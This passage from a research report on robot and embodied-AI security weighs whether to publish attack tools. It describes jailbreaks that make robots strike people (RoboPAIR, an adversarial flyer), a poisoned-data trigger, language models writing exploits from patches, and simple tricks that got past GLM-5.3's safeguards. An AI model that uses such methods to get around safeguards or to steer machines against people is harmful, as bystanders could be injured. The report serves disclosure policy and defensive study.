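Defenders also have less time to respond. An intruder in an office network often has to look around before doing much damage, which gives the owner a chance to notice. VicOne's *How Physical AI Challenges Traditional Security Assumptions for Autonomous Systems* argues that with robots, less time can pass between an intrusion and its physical effects. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes researchers who took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and made it move.

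Turning off a compromised robot can be dangerous, even though that is the usual emergency response for a computer. IOActive (2026), a security firm, reported that an attacker could cut the suction of a window-cleaning robot while it was working. Without suction, the robot can fall. A humanoid can also fall if it is turned off, because it needs its motors to stay upright. A 40 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 metres a second has 45 joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times its speed squared). If its motors cut out and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 270 joules (mass times gravity times height), six times as much. Whether it is safer to stop, sit down or finish the current step depends on the robot and on who is nearby.

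An attacker can also use a stop command to cause harm. INCIBE says a stranger on the Vision 60's Wi-Fi can trigger functions that include its emergency stop.

Robots of the same model run the same software, so one flaw can affect all of them. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, gained access to thousands of other people's DJI vacuums while trying to steer his own new one with a PlayStation controller. DJI patched that flaw within weeks, according to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026). In the Shark case, tokay0 watched one Amazon region for 24 hours and saw 673,816 vacuums that appeared vulnerable based on their normal traffic, though he did not test them individually.

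The average number of robots hijacked per year doesn't show the risk of many being hijacked at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, each with an independent 1% chance of being hijacked in a year. Attackers would take over about ten a year, at different times, and the company could learn from the earliest cases. Now suppose all the robots share one flaw, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses it on the whole fleet. The average is still ten a year, but when the attack happens, all 1,000 robots fail at once. A hospital could cope with an occasional faulty delivery robot much more easily than with losing all of them.

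Owners often keep industrial equipment for a decade or more, and an exploit remains useful as long as somebody runs the unpatched version. Manufacturers also repeat old mistakes in new products. In 2017 IOActive's researchers found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, and in 2026 the firm was still finding the same types of flaw.

### What limits the damage

Many robots are too small or slow to do serious harm by hitting someone. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, 1/250 as much as the walking humanoid above. Someone could still trip over it, and its camera may be a greater danger than its movement. The number of vulnerable robots is therefore a bad measure of physical risk. The Shark flaw affected far more machines than the Vision 60 flaws, but an attacker steering a vacuum would probably do less physical harm than one steering a Vision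 60.

Speed matters more than weight, because halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. But a speed limit protects people from an attacker only if the attacker can't remove it. Someone who controls the computer that enforces a software limit may be able to turn it off. A weak motor or a low gear ratio still limits the robot after a complete takeover, and a physical button that cuts the power without involving the main computer can still stop it. The button helps only if someone is close enough to press it and the robot can lose power safely.

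Payload and reach also limit the harm a robot can do. A robot arm bolted to a bench can't follow anyone, although it may be strong enough to kill someone within reach. Mobile robots can move to their victims, but they tend to carry less and must run on batteries. The object a robot holds can matter more than its strength, as the knife in the RedVLA tests showed.

Attackers may also have to be nearby, which exposes them to cameras and witnesses and limits how many robots they can reach. The database's headline figure of 79.1% doesn't show how often this is the case, because it combines attacks over a network with attacks from close range. Someone has to be on the Vision 60's local network to attack it, whereas the Shark flaw worked over the internet. The 167 robot flaws that need no login can be exploited over a network, so an attacker could be far away if the robot is reachable. An owner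 can remove much of that danger by keeping the robot on a separate network without outside access.

Some attacks that require being nearby still work from a fair distance, though. A person wearing a powered exoskeleton can't step away from it, and IOActive found that an attacker up to 70 metres away could command the motors of one without logging in.

### Demonstrations, accidents and attacks

The most dramatic footage of hijacked robots comes from demonstrations. *Two Ways to Break a Robot*, an article by the investment firm Activant Capital, reports that a Unitree G1 hit a mannequin over the head after a spoken command at the Shanghai contest in late 2025. At the Taiwanese conference, VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When they put a flyer with bold text about combat in front of the picture, the dog raised its paws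 to punch. The researchers chose the robot and the setting in both cases, and VicOne attacked a model it had trained itself. The demonstrations show that an attacker can cause such movements, but not how often an attack would succeed against a stranger's robot.

Accidents show how badly a robot can hurt someone, but they don't show that an attacker could cause the same movement. Citing accident figures as a reason to keep attack tools secret would therefore exaggerate the danger of publishing them, unless the tools could reproduce the accidents.

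None of the three repair cases involves a known attack on a customer. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence of attacks on Shark owners, INCIBE lists no exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws, and CISA knew of none for the CODESYS flaw as of its December assessment. CISA made that assessment within days of the flaw's disclosure, so it offers little reassurance that the flaw won't be exploited while half the products still lack a patch.

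Injuries caused by attacks could also be hard to recognise. A robot arm that swings too far looks much the same whether the cause is a worn part, a bad update or an intruder, and an intruder with full control may be able to delete the logs. Unless investigators check the robot's software for tampering, they may record an attack as an accident.

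## Hacking agents and AI-written exploits: does withholding code still slow attackers?

Half of the robot flaws in the community's database have no confirmed fix, so a researcher may withhold exploit code in the hope of protecting owners for months. McKee of Rapid7, writing in SC Media, dismisses this as "security through obscurity". AI seems to strengthen the case for publishing. If anyone can get a model that writes exploits from a description or a patch, keeping code private mainly hurts the people who wanted it for testing.

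### Writing exploits from patches

Working backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes used to take specialists a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested six of the company's models on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the changed source code, a vulnerable version and a patched version, but no advisory or internet access. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the company's best public model at the time, wrote two.

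Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview still used 21 patches to produce eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those.

None of these exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and the Windows exploits work only if the attacker already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues add that a real attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

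The evidence that an AI can write an exploit from a description alone is a little weaker. *FORGE* (2026) cites an earlier system, CVE-GENIE, that reproduced 51% of 841 published flaws from their catalogue entries and source code, at a cost of $2.77 per flaw. But *AXE* (2026) notes that some of the entries also contained details of how to exploit the flaws.

Models can also find flaws that nobody has described to them. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can exploit real flaws, 69 of Mythos Preview's solutions used a route other than the intended one. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given a body of code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known bugs. In the break-even calculation, this ability raises the rate of attacks that would happen without a release, which makes secrecy less valuable and quick repair more valuable.

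### Who has a model that can do this

Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, but the Chinese company Z.ai soon released a comparable model, GLM-5.3, with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the findings suit their employer.

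Epoch AI, a separate research group, got similar results. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six Firefox versions released in September and October. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. All six attacks succeeded, and loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, the fastest took 12 hours, and no provider's safeguards stopped any of them. But attacks on Chrome failed even after the team spent about $100,000 on them.

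Ament and colleagues don't rule out that a more capable open-weight model would succeed against Chrome. They mention early test results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Developers may find it hard to keep such skills out of a model, because much of the skill seems to come from general programming ability. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, and notes that Anthropic had not trained it for hacking.

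Open-weight models are also catching up with the best closed models sooner on hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that they trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

It is less clear how much attackers use these models. More than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider. An article on Lawfare, a site about security and law, describes an intruder who gave Claude vague instructions and let it find exposed services, write the exploit code and collect the data. The intruder used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the article argues that a model running on the attacker's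 own computer could now do the same work.

### Defenders have the models too

A model that can write an exploit for an attacker can also write one for an owner who wants to check a robot. As these models improve, withholding code provides less protection, but published code also becomes less useful. McKee's argument covers only the first effect.

Withholding code could still hurt defenders more than attackers if defenders had worse access to models, and some do. *ExploitGym* reports that OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit that GPT-5.5 tried to write under the standard prompt. An engineer who uses an approved commercial service may therefore get a refusal, while a criminal can download GLM-5.3. The engineer can also download GLM-5.3 unless the employer forbids it, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model.

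The evidence about AI-written exploits is also a reason to publish less. A researcher who worries that a description is enough to recreate an exploit can withhold both the description and the code. Ament and colleagues similarly recommend that software developers keep a security fix private until they are ready to ship it. Once a patch or a full technical account is out, withholding the code may delay an attacker with a few thousand dollars by only a day or two, but it still stops people who have neither the money nor the patience. For instance, a model could probably rebuild much of the UniPwn exploit today from the detailed account of it, but a teenager with an Android phone would find the ready-made app much easier.

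### What a robot attacker still needs

The software experiments depended on having a target for the model to attack. In the Windows tests, the model could run its code on a live machine, watch the crash and try again. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, before it reached a cost of $1,000 per attack. CVE-GENIE couldn't set up the vulnerable software for 110 of its 841 flaws.

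The obvious place to test an exploit for a robot is on the robot itself, but a G1 costs about ten times as much as one of the Windows exploits. An attacker could work on a copy of the robot's software instead, but somebody first has to extract it and get past any encryption. A published tool that unpacks a robot's firmware may therefore help an attacker who has an AI model more than an exploit for a single flaw would, because the model can search the unpacked software for other flaws. Makris released a tool of roughly this kind in February 2026.

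Even with a working exploit, an attacker has to get within Bluetooth range of a G1 or join a Vision 60's Wi-Fi, and a language model can't provide that access. The argument about software applies much better to flaws like the one in Shark's vacuums, which attackers could exploit over the internet.

Faster exploit writing matters less when patching is slow. Among the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time between a fix becoming public and its release to users was 19 days. With that delay, an exploit that takes 30 days to write is ready only after users have the fix, while one that takes a day leaves them exposed for 18 days. If a robot's owner installs the patch after 180 days, the same speed-up lengthens the exposure from 150 days to 179, about a fifth. For robots, the bigger change is that more people can write exploits. Xiao and colleagues expect devices with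 fixed maintenance schedules or vendor-locked firmware, which include many robots, to become more exposed as the cost of writing exploits falls.

Withholding the code for a jailbreak generator now slows attackers even less. A coding model could probably turn RoboPAIR's published pseudocode into a working program in an afternoon, so it matters little whether the original code was released.

### CAI and the Unitree G1

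Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, has released Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework for hacking agents that carry out parts of a security test themselves. The company's founder, Mayoral-Vilches, used it in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, published in September 2025, a day before UniPwn.

Mayoral-Vilches took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, copied its files and watched its network traffic. The robot encrypted its settings twice but used fixed keys, so someone with a copy of the files could decrypt the settings on another machine. It also kept sending camera, microphone and motor data to outside servers without telling the owner or asking permission. Mayoral-Vilches then ran an AI hacking agent, built with the CAI framework, on the robot. The agent mapped Unitree's cloud service and prepared an attack on it.

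This shows that a hijacked humanoid can serve as a base for attacking computer networks, a risk that a count of physical injuries would miss. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could break into a stranger's robot, because CAI was working inside a machine the researcher had already opened up. The agent also only prepared for an attack and did not carry one out.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that vendors often ship insecure robots and take years on average to fix known flaws, and that good defences come from studying real attacks. The study concludes that humanoids need AI security agents that can adapt to new threats. A company that makes such agents has an interest in that conclusion, although the complaint about slow vendors fits much of the evidence from other sources. The argument is also a clearer case for giving these agents to defenders than for giving them to everyone. Now that GLM-5.3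 is available, CAI probably adds only modestly to what an attacker can do, since the language model supplies most of the skill.

The study's appendices contain reconstructed source code and decryption tools for the G1, but Mayoral-Vilches removed the server addresses. This gives the servers some protection but does little for G1 owners, because the tools make their robots easier to study.

### Withholding the method as well as the code

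Anthropic and OpenAI have been far more secretive about their findings in cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing the methods or the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

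Withholding only the code would make little sense if a description can be enough to build an attack, and the companies have withheld both. Secrecy is also more likely to work here than with a browser flaw. Attackers have no patch to compare with the old code, because the weakness is in the mathematics and the remedy is to move to different encryption. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

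Anthropic was much more open about attacks that affected no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted to restrict the research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request as of 4 December. Two days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, and that some intelligence officials feared China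 could steal the work.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) opposes slowing the research. She calls responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time to respond, but argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field's growth. The joint statement still supports her point about confinement, since two competing companies made such discoveries within months of each other. A pause reduces what a thief could steal from those companies, but it doesn't stop a third laboratory from making the same discoveries.

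A robotics researcher faces the same choice on a smaller scale. The researcher can keep searching for flaws and reporting them to the vendor while publishing little. But a private collection of working exploits is also worth stealing, and the researcher's laptop is probably easier to break into than Anthropic's systems.

### Restricted release for a robot harness

Most experience with restricted release comes from AI companies. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues credit it with finding more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the defenders' head start lasted four to five months. OpenAI initially limited its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

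A few months could be enough for the developer of a robot policy to retrain it on dangerous scenes. It is probably too short for a maker that has to redesign hardware. Four kinds of restriction seem possible for a robot harness, and their costs fall on different people:

| Restriction | Best use | Cost to small makers | Cost to independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors first | Faults in a few known policies | May not be on the list | Can't check the repairs until later |
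| Vetted laboratories | Searches for ways to cause serious injury | Need a partner or an application | May be refused without an institution |
| Simulators only | Testing VLAs without owning a robot | Need a simulation of their own robot | Must build any link to hardware |
| Delayed code | Flaws with a repair date | Must wait or rebuild the tool | Can't easily reproduce the results |

Giving the harness to vendors first works only if the author knows who the vendors are. A start-up that has built a kitchen robot on π0.5 may be unknown to everyone except Physical Intelligence, which would have to pass on the warning. The arrangement also needs a fixed end date, because otherwise a vendor could keep the harness private by never finishing its repairs, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the robot had become safer.

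Vetting users can remain effective for longer, but someone has to decide who gets access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that Anthropic chose the Glasswing participants and that outside researchers could use only public models. Under a similar scheme for robots, tokay0, who works under a pseudonym, might not qualify, and Taheri and colleagues would have needed permission before they could find the mistakes in RoboGuard's rules. The scheme would be fairer if published criteria decided who could join and small applicants paid nothing.

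A simulator-only release protects less than it appears to, because someone planning to hurt people with a robot can find a dangerous scene in the simulator and then set it up by hand, without connecting the harness to a real one. Leaving out the hardware connection mostly inconveniences people who want to confirm a simulated failure on a real robot. Small robot makers may still benefit from the release, because they can run thousands of tests without breaking anything.

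Delaying the code achieves little if the paper explains the method well enough for a model to recreate the code. The author would have to delay the explanation too and publish only the overall failure rates, which other researchers couldn't check in the meantime. That delay is easier to justify for an exploit than for a jailbreak generator, which no patch will stop.

A hosted test might cost small makers less than any of these. The harness's developers would keep the program on their own computers, let a maker connect its policy over the internet, and send back the scenes in which that policy failed. XPolicyLab already separates the policy from the test program, which would make this practical. The host would need to check that applicants own the policy they submit, since π0.5 is public and an attacker could submit it. Someone would also have to pay for the computing, and a maker might hesitate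 to let strangers see its robot's worst failures.

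## Legal duties to fix flaws and legal protection for those who publish them

A researcher who holds back an attack tool, or shows it only to vendors, relies on the vendors to fix their robots. Until recently, most vendors could ignore a security report with little legal risk. New EU rules will require them to fix flaws, but the rules give researchers no immunity. In the United States and China, a researcher can break the law by releasing a tool.

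### What the EU requires of robot makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It covers robot vacuums, Unitree's robots and the CODESYS software in industrial controllers. Cars, medical devices and certified aircraft have their own rules, so the Act doesn't cover a driverless car or a surgical robot. It also excludes products developed exclusively for defence, but it would probably still cover the Vision 60 if Ghost Robotics sells the same model to civilian security teams.

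A maker is responsible for its own cloud functions as well as the machine, including flaws like the one in Shark's cloud service. Under the European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026, which a final version replaced in July, a service that the maker merely licenses, such as a language model that another company hosts for many customers, isn't part of the product. The maker must still assess the service's risks and limit them on the robot itself, for instance by making the robot check who sent a remote command.

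From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must repair vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide free security updates. They must test their products regularly, publish a contact address for reports and run a coordinated disclosure policy. These duties last at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The period has to reflect how long people will use the product, so a factory arm that owners normally keep for 15 years should get longer support. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

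Some of the smaller requirements address problems from the Unitree cases. Where possible, security updates must install automatically by default and come separately from new features, which might reassure owners who distrust Unitree's firmware. Once a fix is out, the maker must describe the flaw, its severity and the affected products, but it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. If Unitree had had this duty in 2025, the public would probably know when it fixed UniPwn. The rule should also make it easier to tell how many robot flaws without a confirmed fix are still open.

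Most of these rules don't protect robots already in use. A robot placed on the EU market before 11 December 2027 comes under the repair duty only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. But developing a product before the deadline doesn't exempt it, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the final guidance, so a G1 first sold in 2028 would have to comply. Since owners can keep robots for a decade or more, protected and unprotected robots of the same model may be in use together well into the 2030s.

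Manufacturers object to the cost. According to Orrick, the Commission replies that a company must measure risks against the legal standard, not its budget. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to change the product's design or purpose. That is hard on a small firm whose robot needs a new sensor. But the people the robot might hit didn't choose to save money on it, so there is good reason not to let the maker weigh their safety against its costs.

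Industry had a stronger complaint about the cost of fixing flaws. A "substantial modification" makes a product legally new and requires a fresh conformity assessment, so makers might release fewer patches if they feared that each one would count as a substantial modification. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that an industry coalition had raised such concerns and thought the final guidance reduced the problem for routine security fixes.

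### Reports to governments

The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers robots sold before that date. Manufacturers must report any flaw that a malicious person is known to be exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must also tell affected users. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the reporting deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

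A maker must keep reporting attacks on products it no longer has to repair, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An owner could therefore receive an official warning about a robot that nobody is obliged to fix, which would at least give them a reason to disconnect it.

None of the robot disclosures described so far would have required a report, because nobody has publicly documented a malicious attack using those flaws. The legislators also wrote in the Act's introduction that flaws found through good-faith research should not be subject to mandatory notification. The rule may matter more if criminals start hijacking robots, because manufacturers' reports could then supply some of the attack figures missing from every estimate of the harm done by publication.

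Early experience is limited to the reporting website. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the site opened on time, that it is only in English, and that companies can't submit reports automatically. Voluntary reporting is planned for a later phase, so if a robot maker ignores a researcher's emails, the researcher can't yet use the site to alert the authorities. ENISA's first analysis of trends is due by September 2028.

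Security researchers opposed an earlier version of this duty. The Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) would have required manufacturers to give ENISA details of any actively exploited flaw within 24 hours. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security experts warned that governments could use such reports for spying, that thieves could steal them, and that researchers might become less willing to report flaws to vendors. Manufacturers also worry about leaks, because the deadline can fall weeks before they have a fix.

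The final law addresses part of this. The first warning need not include technical details, and the 72-hour notification describes only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. A national response team receives the report together with ENISA and passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The team can delay this for security reasons, such as an ongoing coordinated disclosure, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first gets only an outline.

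A leak would also do less harm because each flaw in these reports is already known to at least one attacker. But other attackers may not know about it, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. In 2025 a confidential report on the Go2 leaked even though Laflamme had given it only to Unitree. The danger seems acceptable for brief warnings about attacks in progress, but it would be much greater if manufacturers had to submit every unpatched flaw along with the exploit.

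### Publishing without the vendor's consent

The EU's rules don't prohibit a researcher from publishing details of a flaw before a fix is ready. A manufacturer's disclosure policy should give the company time to repair a flaw before the details come out, but the duty to have such a policy applies only to manufacturers.

The repair duty weakens the argument for publishing early, because the sooner the law makes vendors fix flaws, the less a researcher can achieve by embarrassing them. In the invented example near the start of this report, a release that tripled the rate of attacks broke even if it cut the repair time from 12 months to four. If the law alone cut the repair time to four months, the same release would break even only if it got the flaw fixed within about 40 days.

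Under the Act, researchers can also complain to a national authority before publishing. Makris and Finisterre spent four months corresponding with Unitree and seem to have had nobody else who could put pressure on the company. For a robot covered by the Act, they could argue to the authority that a repair time of "quarters or years" isn't "without delay", and the authority could demand documents, order corrective measures or fine the company. The Act doesn't set a number of days for a repair, and how quickly authorities will act is unknown. A researcher might reasonably give both the authority and the vendor a deadline.

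The old calculation still applies to robots sold before December 2027, robots that are no longer supported, and robots sold only outside the EU. The Act also does not protect vulnerability researchers from prosecution or lawsuits. In its introduction, the EU's legislators acknowledge that these researchers could face criminal and civil liability in some member states. They encourage those states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but the Act does not require either measure.

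### Copyright law in the United States

Copyright law creates one of the main legal risks for US researchers. A robot's firmware is a copyrighted program, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally makes it unlawful to bypass a technical lock on such a work, even if no one copies it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains that the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years. Good-faith security research has had one since 2015, according to *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, a post by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes.

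The exemption applies only if the researcher acquired the device lawfully or has permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The work must also take place in a setting designed to avoid harm to people, and the results must be used mainly to make that kind of device, or its users, safer. A researcher who buys a G1, straps it to a frame and breaks the encryption on its files fits these conditions well. The exemption less clearly covers repeating tokay0's day-long count of other people's vacuums on the manufacturer's cloud service, because the servers belong to someone else.

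The exemption covers getting around access controls but not distributing tools that do so. Section 1201(a)(2) bans trafficking in technology designed primarily for that purpose, and the Librarian of Congress cannot make exceptions to that ban. A permanent provision, section 1201(j), lets people distribute tools for security testing, but only if the tool's sole purpose is testing authorised by the computer's owner. An author who posts a tool for anyone to download would find it hard to show that this is its sole purpose.

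Section 1201's ban exists to protect copyright, so the legal risk of publishing a tool does not depend on how much damage a robot can do. A program that unpacks encrypted firmware, like the one Makris released in February 2026, is about the riskiest thing a US researcher could publish under that section. RoboPAIR carries much less risk because it breaks no encryption and produces only sentences, although its purpose is to get robots to hurt people.

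Researchers can also face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The copyright exemption from Section 1201 is no defence under that Act. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a manufacturer from suing.

### The 2024 decision on AI research

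In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption to let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms and look for bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The government's telecommunications agency supported an exemption for AI research. Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress accepted all her recommendations. She reasoned that the problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An AI company can close a researcher's account without using copyright law, so a copyright exemption wouldn't prevent that.

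Along with the refusal, the Copyright Office stated that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told Alger that companies had often used the law against security researchers, which discouraged them from starting research. Ellis thought researchers could now use the listed techniques without fear of such legal action.

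The statement is not an exemption, though. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption for AI research probably remains illegal if the purpose is something other than security. Prompting a robot dog to misbehave is therefore unlikely to be a copyright problem. Extracting an encrypted VLA from a robot to see whether it picks up knives is riskier, because a court would have to decide whether that counts as looking for a security flaw.

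### Reporting flaws in China

In China, home to Unitree and an active community of robot hackers, the main legal risk is publishing too early. Under the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, nobody may publish a flaw before the vendor offers a remedy, unless the vendor and the authorities have first assessed the case. The rules also forbid supplying tools made specifically to exploit flaws for harmful purposes, and giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. A researcher in China who released something like UniPwn before the vendor offered a remedy would probably break the law.

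Vendors also have to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. The objection that early reports give governments a stock of usable exploits is much stronger in China than in the EU. A foreign researcher who privately reports a flaw to a Chinese robot maker should assume that the ministry will soon know as well, which is another reason to leave the working exploit out of the first report.

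### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

The EU's repair duty could apply to jailbreaks as well as coding errors. The EU defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". EU law elsewhere defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include an action that harms people other than the system's users. A flaw that lets a stranger make a robot hit someone by talking to it seems to fit. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) supports this reading because it lists poisoned training data and misleading inputs among the "AI specific vulnerabilities" that makers of high-risk AI must address.

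Makers have to "address and remediate" a vulnerability, and this duty may still apply when there is no neat patch, because security updates are only one way of meeting it. For a jailbreak, the maker could add a guardrail or remove the model's ability to take a dangerous action.

A stricter requirement is that products may not go on sale with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Language models have plenty of known jailbreaks, so a literal reading might keep every robot with an LLM planner off the market. But a vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively in practice, so a maker could argue that its guardrail stops jailbroken plans before the robot moves. Given RoboGuard's uneven test results, a regulator might want evidence for that. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws fit together.

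It is unclear whether the CVE catalogue should record the weakness RoboPAIR exploits under each prompt, each robot or the underlying language model. The catalogue's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a robot that obeys a stranger has arguably lost some integrity. An entry doesn't require a patch, since UniPwn had an entry while Unitree had no confirmed fix. But the catalogue separates flaws partly by whether a maker can fix them independently of each other, and RoboPAIR can produce a new prompt whenever the maker blocks an old one.

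Applied to cases from earlier sections, the definitions seem to give these answers:

| Problem | Vulnerability under the EU Act? | Suitable for a CVE entry? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn's shared key | Yes | Yes, it has one | Firmware update |
| Go2's language model can turn off obstacle avoidance | Very probably | Probably | Remove that action |
| RoboPAIR prompts | Probably | Unclear what to count | Guardrail, retraining |
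| MuTRAP's hidden trigger | Probably | Possibly, for a named poisoned file | Replace the file |
| Robot picks up a knife left on a bowl | Doubtful if nobody put it there on purpose | Unlikely | Retraining, hazard detection |

Product-safety law would still cover the knife case, but a security team might reject a report of it, and this is the kind of failure that harnesses like RedVLA find most easily. The Go2 case suggests that researchers can sometimes make a model flaw easier to handle by reporting the permission that makes it dangerous instead of the prompt that triggers it. This helps because a maker can verify that it has removed an action but can never show that no other prompt will work.

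The EU's reporting duty would rarely apply to jailbreaks. A manufacturer must report a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that a malicious person exploited it without the owner's permission. An owner who jailbreaks their own robot to frighten a neighbour has given permission. If a passer-by jailbreaks the robot, it may have no record that distinguishes the command from an ordinary request.

### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

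*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage honest testing because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. It asked companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend accounts for it (a technical one). Longpre also took part in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), on a proposed exemption for AI research that the Office later rejected. The Office based its rejection on platforms' control of accounts, so the companies are best placed to grant the protection researchers wanted.

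*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would be especially useful for robots. A researcher who finds that π0.5 grabs knives could file one report, and it would reach even start-ups the researcher had never heard of. EU law will require only some of this reporting. A company that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains the component, but a developer who gives the component away without making money from it has no manufacturer's duty to warn the companies using it.

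Adopting safe-harbour terms has been voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research, in which a company agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The statement binds only the company that adopts it, and a robot often involves several companies. The RoboPAIR team tested prompts on OpenAI's service and then spoke them to a Unitree robot, so they would have needed promises from both companies.

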